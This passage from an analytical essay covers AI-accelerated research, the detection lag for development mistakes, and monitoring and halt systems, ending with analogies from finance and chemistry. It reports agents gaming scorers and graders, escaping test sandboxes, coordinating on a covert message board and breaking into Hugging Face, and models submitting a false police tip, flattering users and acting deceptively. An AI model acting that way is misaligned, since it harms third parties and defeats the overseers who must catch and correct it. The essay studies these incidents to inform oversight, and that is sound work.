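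METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress because it was about to sell shares. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

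Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own. If so, the pace of decisions roughly doubled while people still directed the work, so keeping humans in charge has not been enough to hold the pace down.

### Why code grows faster than research

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase, Tom's Hardware reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the company merged about eight times as much code per engineer per day as it did in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

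The second possibility applies to more than code. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguishes how much faster people finish tasks from how much more value they produce. When AI makes some tasks very quick, people do more of them, including ones that were not worth doing before. The gain in speed on individual tasks can then be much larger than the gain in value.

Coding is only part of research, so research output need not grow as fast as the amount of code, even if every line is as good as before. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to *C*^(1/3) × *W*^(2/3), where *C* is the amount of code and *W* is all the other work. Eight times as much code would then double output if the other work stayed the same, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from several standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher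 gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling and his conclusion.

When researchers become more productive, the company's overall progress also speeds up by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier assessment, estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering yields only a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speed-up in overall progress, because engineering is one part of research labour and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest.

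The same gap appears at Anthropic, which runs an internal test of how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it run about 52 times as fast. METR estimates that the company's overall pace has only doubled.

### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Better models help researchers find further improvements, but later improvements are usually harder to find. Testing ideas also takes computing power, which does not grow just because models get better. Progress will keep accelerating only if the help from better models outweighs these limits.

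Eth and Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, framed the question in 2025 around a number *r*: how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles. If *S* is the quality of the software and *Q* is the total research so far, then

*S* ∝ *Q*^*r*,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A low *r* means that ideas are getting harder to find quickly.

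A second number, φ, is needed for how strongly better software raises the amount of research done each week. Let that amount be proportional to *S*^φ. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, software that was twice as good would do twice as much research, and φ would be 1. It is lower if people still do some of the work or if experiments have to wait for computing power. Substituting the first relation into the second makes weekly research proportional to *Q*^(φ*r*), so total research grows at a proportional rate of

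(d*Q*/d*t*)/*Q* ∝ *Q*^(φ*r* − 1).

If φ*r* > 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and the loop sustains its own acceleration. If φ*r* < 1, the rate falls and the loop fades unless something else drives it. With full automation and no other bottleneck, φ = 1, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes *r* > 1, the same as Forethought's.

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of total research raises the growth rate by about 41% when φ = 1, but lowers it by about 16% when φ = 0.5. So even when ideas are equally hard to find, the growth rate can rise or fall depending on how much people and computing power limit the research. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed this question in a July 2026 METR note on a paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

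In practice, companies keep adding staff and computing power. If these raise research effort at a steady rate *n*, and φ*r* is below 1, total research eventually grows at the rate *n*/(1 − φ*r*). The feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − φ*r*), which is 2 when φ*r* is 0.5. A company could thus double its pace, and keep it doubled, with a loop half as strong as a self-sustaining one. METR's estimate does not show that φ*r* has passed 1.

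If Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak also applies to φ*r*, then φ*r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback would eventually raise the pace by only 11% to 25%. That is much less than the 1.7-fold pace implied by METR's 80%, which would need a φ*r* of about 0.4. Both estimates can still be roughly right, because the steady-state formula leaves out temporary jumps. A company's pace can jump when it first adopts a powerful tool, then fall as the problems get harder.

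Naam also doubts that we can learn much about research from benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside the companies. In that data, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustments) and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This is good evidence against reading benchmark time horizons literally, but weaker evidence about the pace of research, because AI can speed up a project a great deal by doing many short tasks.

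He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR rules out only faster scaling of training compute, so faster growth in staff, data and computing power for experiments could still explain some of the acceleration. In the model, that would be a rise in *n* rather than in φ.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, calls the process "lossy" self-improvement. He accepts that models help to build their successors, but expects friction to offset enough of the gain to prevent a runaway loop. In the model, friction lowers φ, and φ may fall further as automation advances, because the tasks that AI can't do take up a growing share of the remaining time. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view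 of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that finding.

### What the public indices show

Public data show a speed-up, but much of it began before AI agents could have caused it. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its own index, a mathematics index, and METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

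In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to argue against METR's explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If coding agents had doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

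This is somewhat compatible with METR's account, in which other causes played a large role in late 2025 and AI played the larger role only by October 2026. But if the pace has stayed about the same since the break, AI's contribution must have grown just as the earlier boost faded. That is possible, but it would be a bit of a coincidence.

Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case for continuing acceleration. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger line of models, and an unchanged pace otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replots METR's data and finds that they also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The later pace matters more for reversibility than the jump does, because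 a single jump does not make later work accumulate any faster.

### From capability to compounding

If everything a company does speeds up by the same factor, the compounding rate also rises by that factor. The table shows this for the earlier example with *g* = 0.2, an eight-week correction time and a repair budget of 100*c*.

| Speed-up | *g* (per week) | Point of no return *T*\* | Cost of undoing after 8 weeks |
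|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 23 weeks | 5*c* |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 18 weeks | 8*c* |
| 1.9 | 0.38 | 12 weeks | 21*c* |
| 3 | 0.60 | 7.7 weeks | about 120*c* |

At METR's central estimate, the repair is still practical for the company, but at a threefold speed-up it isn't. The starting value of *g* is invented, so the table can't show whether Anthropic has reached that point. It does show that whether a mistake is practically irreversible could depend on whether the speed-up is 1.3 or 3, both of which METR considers possible.

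Capability is also only a proxy for how many later choices depend on an earlier one. A company can improve its models by buying more computing power without making its projects more dependent on each other. Dependence can also grow without any gain in capability, as when OpenAI's models passed on their habit of mentioning goblins. Code volume may be a better proxy in one respect, because even code of little value may need checking or rewriting if it relies on a faulty choice. But a count of merged lines also includes code unrelated to that choice.

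A company could directly measure how development choices compound by recording how many later datasets, rewards and training runs use the output of a given data filter or grading model, and how that number grows from week to week. It would need much the same records to find everything that a faulty filter had affected.

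## How long errors go unnoticed

The worked examples so far assumed a correction time of eight weeks. In the cases that AI companies have disclosed, mistakes lasted from a few days to about seven months. The response can take hundreds of times less time than the detection lag, which is the part of the correction time before anyone notices the bad effect.

### Mistakes by people

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, far too eager to please. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

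OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

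OpenAI noticed the problem in three days and fixed it in about five, probably before anyone had built much on the new version. It could restore the old model but could not take back the advice people had already received. The goblin habit also came from a reward people had set, but it lasted longer because it had reached GPT-5.5 before OpenAI removed the cause.

A few data-labelling contractors at Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to the company's models and used it outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, so almost all of that time passed before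 the company knew.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

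The trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the store became a message board. People came across parts of the problem several times:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
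- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity had knocked the store offline, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and closed the holes it had found. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how significant the message board was, and the company resumed testing on 7 July.
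- **8 July:** Agents got back online and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of computers in under 13 hours.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and realised that its own agents were the intruders.

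OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to trace it to its own agents. The message board went unnoticed for only about two weeks, but the tests continued for 55 days after it was first seen. For most of that time, someone at the company knew about part of the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop it understood how serious it was.

Meanwhile, the fault had spread to another model. On 11 June, OpenAI began training the research model that drove most of the attack, and gave it access to the message board during training, according to a timeline compiled from a company talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for improvised cooperation. Closing the board on 26 May would have kept the new model from training with it, but might not have prevented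 the break-in. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of that model and the models derived from it.

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but no one can reliably take back the four private code repositories the agents downloaded or the private data they posted publicly.

The agents chose to break in, but people had given them a shared login to the software store, set them tasks that may have been impossible, and let the test go on after the June alert. This makes it hard to classify the case as an AI's mistake or a human one.

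### Smaller mistakes that lasted longer

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

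Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic ended the testing process that produced the tip and added another check for future tests, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports. The tip did not harm the murder inquiry because it went to spam and never reached investigators. The police had it in their records the whole time but had no reason to look for it.

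The longest lag followed a mistake in cybersecurity tests that an outside company had built for Anthropic's models. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Claude attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such cases on 30 July, after a review of about 141,000 old transcripts. The review missed a separate batch. Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

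### A conference where nobody read the complaints

Google DeepMind set up a simulated mathematics conference in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 conjectures. According to the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*), the agents started at 11:18 and had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15. At that point, one agent discovered that it could trick the automatic grader into accepting worthless proofs. The system filed every accepted answer in a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. In the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

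Nine agents used the trick freely, and another five refused at first but then gave in. Twenty-four objected. Some warned other agents or stopped work in protest, and several sent the organisers technical proposals for fixing the grader. The other 62 never noticed the cheating. No one monitored the complaints channel during the run. The researchers used it as a log to analyse afterwards, according to passages skybrian reproduced in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

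Some of the agents noticed the fault while the run was still going, but they could not remove the false proofs or stop the cheats. A crude automatic alarm on the acceptance rate might have worked better than the complaints channel, because the rate nearly doubled, from about 0.65 to 1.26 answers per minute, just as the agents reached the harder problems. The researchers lost little because they could run the experiment again, but a company training its next model on the accepted proofs would have had to find and remove 34 bad ones, along with anything it had already built on them.

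### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who made the choice | When | Noticed | Stopped or fixed | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | People at OpenAI | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April; testers had doubts before launch | 27–29 April | Advice that users had already received |
| Access to Anthropic's models | Contractors | Early 2026, for several weeks | April, from an outside tip | Within 90 minutes | Whatever the contractors had already done with the models |
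| Tests left online | People set up the tests; Claude attacked real systems | January 2026 (earliest known) | August | No date disclosed | The intrusions |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's agents, in tests that people ran | Message board 12 May 2026; break-in 11–13 July | Board 26 May; link to the break-in 20 July | 20 July | Exposure of private code and data |
| False police tip | Claude | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | After 28 September | Little; the tip went to spam |
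| Simulated conference | Gemini agents | 12:15 on the day of the run | By some agents during the run; by people afterwards | Not during the run | Little; the researchers could repeat it |

These six cases can't show whether mistakes by AI systems take longer to find than mistakes by people. The ranges of detection times overlap, and in two cases both people and AI systems contributed to the mistake. The mistakes also differed in how visible they were. A vast number of people used the flattering model, and some complained, while the false tip was one entry in one website's records. If a careless employee had sent the tip, it might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

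The sample is also badly skewed. Companies can only disclose mistakes they have found, so the mistakes that take longest to find are missing. Most of the cases are security incidents, which companies are more likely to announce than a poor choice of training data. Only the GPT-4o update was mainly a choice about how to train a model. It was also the most visible to the public and among the quickest to be fixed, so it may make companies seem faster at finding training mistakes than they usually are.

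The cases show that leading companies can take eight weeks or more to correct an error, so the earlier examples were not far-fetched. They also show that people sometimes carry on after a warning. OpenAI's staff launched GPT-4o despite their testers' doubts, and they let the hacking test continue after the alert in June. Having people in charge did not guarantee a quick correction in either case.

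### Why more output can mean a longer lag

As AI agents write more, people can read a smaller share of it. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each write about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day together. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, around one ten-thousandth of that output. Lermen projects that the gap will widen another hundredfold in four years if computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate.

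The number of agents is realistic. Anthropic had about 30,000 working at once on its busiest internal platform in August, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). A thousand tokens a second is fast for a single agent, but even if the total output were a hundred times smaller, the readers would see only about 1% of it. They don't need to read everything, since much of it is routine.

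The effect of volume depends on the kind of fault. Suppose reviewers read a random fraction *p* of the output and a fault leaves *n* recognisable traces a week. They will find *pn* traces a week on average, so the first will take about 1/(*pn*) weeks to find on average. If they read 1% of the output and the fault leaves five traces a week, the average wait is about 20 weeks.

If output grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they will read only 0.1% of it. If the fault still leaves five traces a week, the expected wait rises to 200 weeks. But if the fault affects a fixed share of the output, it will leave 50 traces a week, and the expected wait will still be 20 weeks. A habit that shows up in many of a model's answers, like flattery, can therefore be found quickly however much the model writes. If a fault leaves only one trace, as the police tip did, random reviewing will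 miss it with probability 1 − *p*, which is 99.9% in this example. Even where the wait stays at 20 weeks, a company that works faster will build more on the fault in that time.

Reviewers also have to understand what they read. Wijk and his two colleagues knew which incident they were investigating and roughly when it had happened, but they still had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' work. They spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 in computing credits, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

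Lermen adds that people check less carefully after the first few rounds of work turn out fine, and also after false alarms. If so, hiring more reviewers would shorten the lag by less than the calculation above implies.

### What automated monitoring gives back

AI systems can read as fast as other AI systems write. Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security signals. AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, where people would usually have needed days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had to run a model on its own computers because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests containing records of the attack.

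Monitoring can eliminate the delay in detecting errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the test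 continued unless someone decided to stop it.

OpenAI believes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company built the system knowing what had happened, and an unfamiliar problem will be harder to recognise. METR has also deliberately looked for weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

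OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If all of that came out of research, the research would slow by about 17%. If a monitor cut the correction time from eight weeks to one day, that would be a 98% reduction. For any fault the monitor can recognise, monitoring therefore keeps choices reversible with far less delay to research than slowing development by the same factor.

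OpenAI's monitors look for misbehaviour such as unauthorised access, deception and sabotage, but many bad development choices involve none of these. If an agent wrote a flawed data filter in good faith, its reasoning would look innocent, and the company would still have to discover from the finished model that it was overconfident. Monitoring has probably reduced the time it takes to notice misconduct much more than the time it takes to notice honest mistakes. Faults that an AI system hides or passes on are even harder to detect.

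### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI can now also respond much faster. Its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier, and the software that runs a model needs permission before the model produces an answer. Once someone halts a job, Control Room refuses its requests within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, arises because the software stores permissions for a short time. A monitoring model can halt a job without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked until it works again.

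The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor triggers the halt. In the earlier example, a company took six weeks to detect a mistake and two to respond. Cutting the response to 35 seconds would still leave a correction time of six weeks. At a compounding rate of 1, undoing the choice would then cost about 400*c* instead of 2,980*c*, still four times what the company is willing to pay. Halting a job doesn't repair datasets or models the job has already affected.

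When people have to make the decision, the 30-minute targets matter more than the 35 seconds. The targets allow half an hour to send an alert and another half-hour to rule out a false alarm. The agents at DeepMind's conference used up the remaining problems in less than half an hour. For something that spreads that quickly, the monitor has to be able to stop the work without waiting for a person.

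OpenAI has twice responded to problems by stopping more than a single job. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model might have critical hacking abilities, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In September, a monitor caught a research model communicating with an outside chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. In the model's terms, a pause brings *g* close to zero for the affected work while people catch up. It delays far more work than halting one job, but it also helps when nobody yet knows how far a problem has spread.

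Shortly after the September pause began, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI measured these faults before release, whereas it had no launch test for GPT-4o's fault and overrode the testers who sensed it. The company hopes to use Astra's base model for later versions.

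## Cases in which speed and decider come apart

Separating the effect of speed from that of the decision-maker requires cases where only one of them changes. AI companies' own incidents provide few, because the work was nearly always fast, and people and AI systems often shared the blame. Share trading, software and industrial chemistry have longer records.

| Who decided | Fast | Slow or interrupted |
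|---|---|---|
| People | Knight Capital's faulty installation (2012); CrowdStrike's faulty update (2024) | Leaded petrol; CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer |
| Machines | Share trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010 | Futures trading the same day, after a five-second pause |

The bottom-right cell matters most for the claim, which predicts that a slow machine leaves as much room for correction as a slow person. It also has the weakest evidence, since it contains only one brief pause.

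### A server that a technician missed

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later penalised the firm, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 staff had moved the counter that this old function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

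When orders using the switch reached the eighth server, it sent out smaller orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades and ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. People had made every choice that led to this. The SEC warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". This warning is close to the causal part of the claim.

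The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. They piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, so an automatic stop might have ended the trading within about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. It relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began making the same mistake as the eighth.

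Knight installed the code slowly, in stages over several days, but this precaution could not reveal the fault because the trading programme that used the switch only began on 1 August. That morning, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

### An update that took 78 minutes to withdraw

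The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

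Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that more than 97% of its Windows software was back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The choice was reversible in practice, but the repair took ten days.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike added more stages and checks to its releases, as its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes. If the same people had made the same mistake but had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited for them to load it, about 85,000 would have crashed before they found out, instead of 8.5 million.

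Releasing CrowdStrike's update in stages would have worked because the fault appeared as soon as a computer loaded the update. Knight's fault stayed hidden until someone used the switch. A flawed data filter for an AI model may be more like Knight's fault if its effects only appear after a successor model has trained on the filtered data.

Knight and CrowdStrike show that having a human decide doesn't keep a choice reversible when its effects spread at machine speed. This is evidence against the idea that our protection depends on who decides. But humans made the original choice in both cases, so the cases don't rule out that a machine's mistakes would be even harder to undo.

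### Five seconds in May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports the investigation by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts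 but increased their holdings by only about 200. As volume rose, the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

The price of the E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover.

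Machines were making many of the trading decisions before and after the pause. The program that had helped to start the crash kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed how they traded when prices fell. The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to understand what was happening, so human judgement during it probably doesn't explain the recovery. This is good evidence that an interruption can help without putting people back in charge, though prices might have started rising at that moment anyway.

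The same fund company had made a similar sale within the previous year. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. In the earlier sale, the company did some of the trading by hand and used programs that took price and time into account. The market was also under stress on 6 May. Speed, decider and circumstances all differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

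The market for individual shares fared worse. Many firms' trading systems paused separately, and their staff had to decide whether to continue. Some firms withdrew from the market completely. Others traded by hand, but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume and had to concentrate on a few shares. Some shares had so few buyers or sellers left that they traded for a penny or for $100,000. People did take over from machines in this case, but the rest of the market did not slow down.

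That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. CME testified to the Senate that it had cancelled no trades in the futures market. People who had sold shares at half their earlier price had to accept the loss, because a 50% drop did not meet the 60% cut-off.

Speed made Knight's loss enormous, but it was still technically possible to reverse the trades, and regulators could have let exchanges cancel more of them in this case too. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, refused to allow cancellations beyond the existing rules, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. She saw no good reason to spread Knight's losses across the market. How much of the mistake could be undone therefore depended partly on a decision about who should pay for it.

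### Do trading halts calm markets?

After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. Schapiro said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that the pauses had helped to limit the effects of Knight's error, but later research is less favourable.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared 195 pauses on the NASDAQ exchange with 1,755 similar price movements from before the pause rule existed. Pauses tended to break the price trend. Traders used the five-minute pause to place orders against the trend, and the price soon settled near a new level. But compared with the earlier price movements, prices were more volatile in the half-hour before a pause and twice as volatile for about half an hour after it. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading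 more expensive.

The rise beforehand fits what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade first, pushing the price towards the trigger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the effect in a mathematical model of market-wide halts. In the model, investors sell early to avoid being stuck with shares they can't sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The researchers also found that volatility in E-Mini futures between 2013 and 2020 rose faster and faster as the market approached the level for a halt (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

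Trading halts worked especially badly in China. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide halt that took effect after a 5% fall, a tight limit for a market with large daily swings. Prices fell far enough to trigger it on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

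The exchanges are more positive. Circuit breakers halted US stock trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges prepared with advice from large trading firms, concludes that the halts appear to have calmed volatility without causing harm. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, adds that traders held back just before these halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Both bodies represent organisations that run such halts. They also relied largely on comparing the market before and after each halt, and volatility that has just peaked often falls anyway.

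Hautsch and Horvath's study is more convincing because it had a comparison group, although that group came from an earlier period. Their results suggest that a pause can stop a runaway price but unsettles the market around it. Better design could reduce this disruption. Chen recommends setting the trigger based on how much a market normally moves, and *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues that a trigger based on volatility would weaken the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt. An AI company that expected a pause at a known level of capability would have a similar reason to rush through its work beforehand.

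### Slow choices with lasting damage

In 1923, American filling stations began selling leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and public health experts warned about lead in exhaust fumes at a government conference the following year. The industry kept selling leaded petrol, and the United States only began to phase it out in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Much of the lead is still in the soil, and nobody can undo the damage it did to children's brains.

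Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 as a safe alternative to the poisonous or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and manufacturers found substitutes. But the gases already in the air will take decades to break down, and the ozone layer over Antarctica is not expected to recover until about 2066, according to a United Nations-backed assessment in 2022.

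People made these choices, and the harm grew over decades, so slowness does not make a choice safe. In the earlier model, a long correction time can outweigh a low compounding rate. Suppose use of a chemical grows at a rate of 0.1 a year, about fifty times slower than the lowest weekly rate in the earlier examples. Over 46 years, the time from the invention of CFCs to the 1974 warning, use would grow about 99-fold, compared with tenfold at half that rate. Slower growth reduces the damage, but how slow it needs to be depends on how long the harm takes to find.

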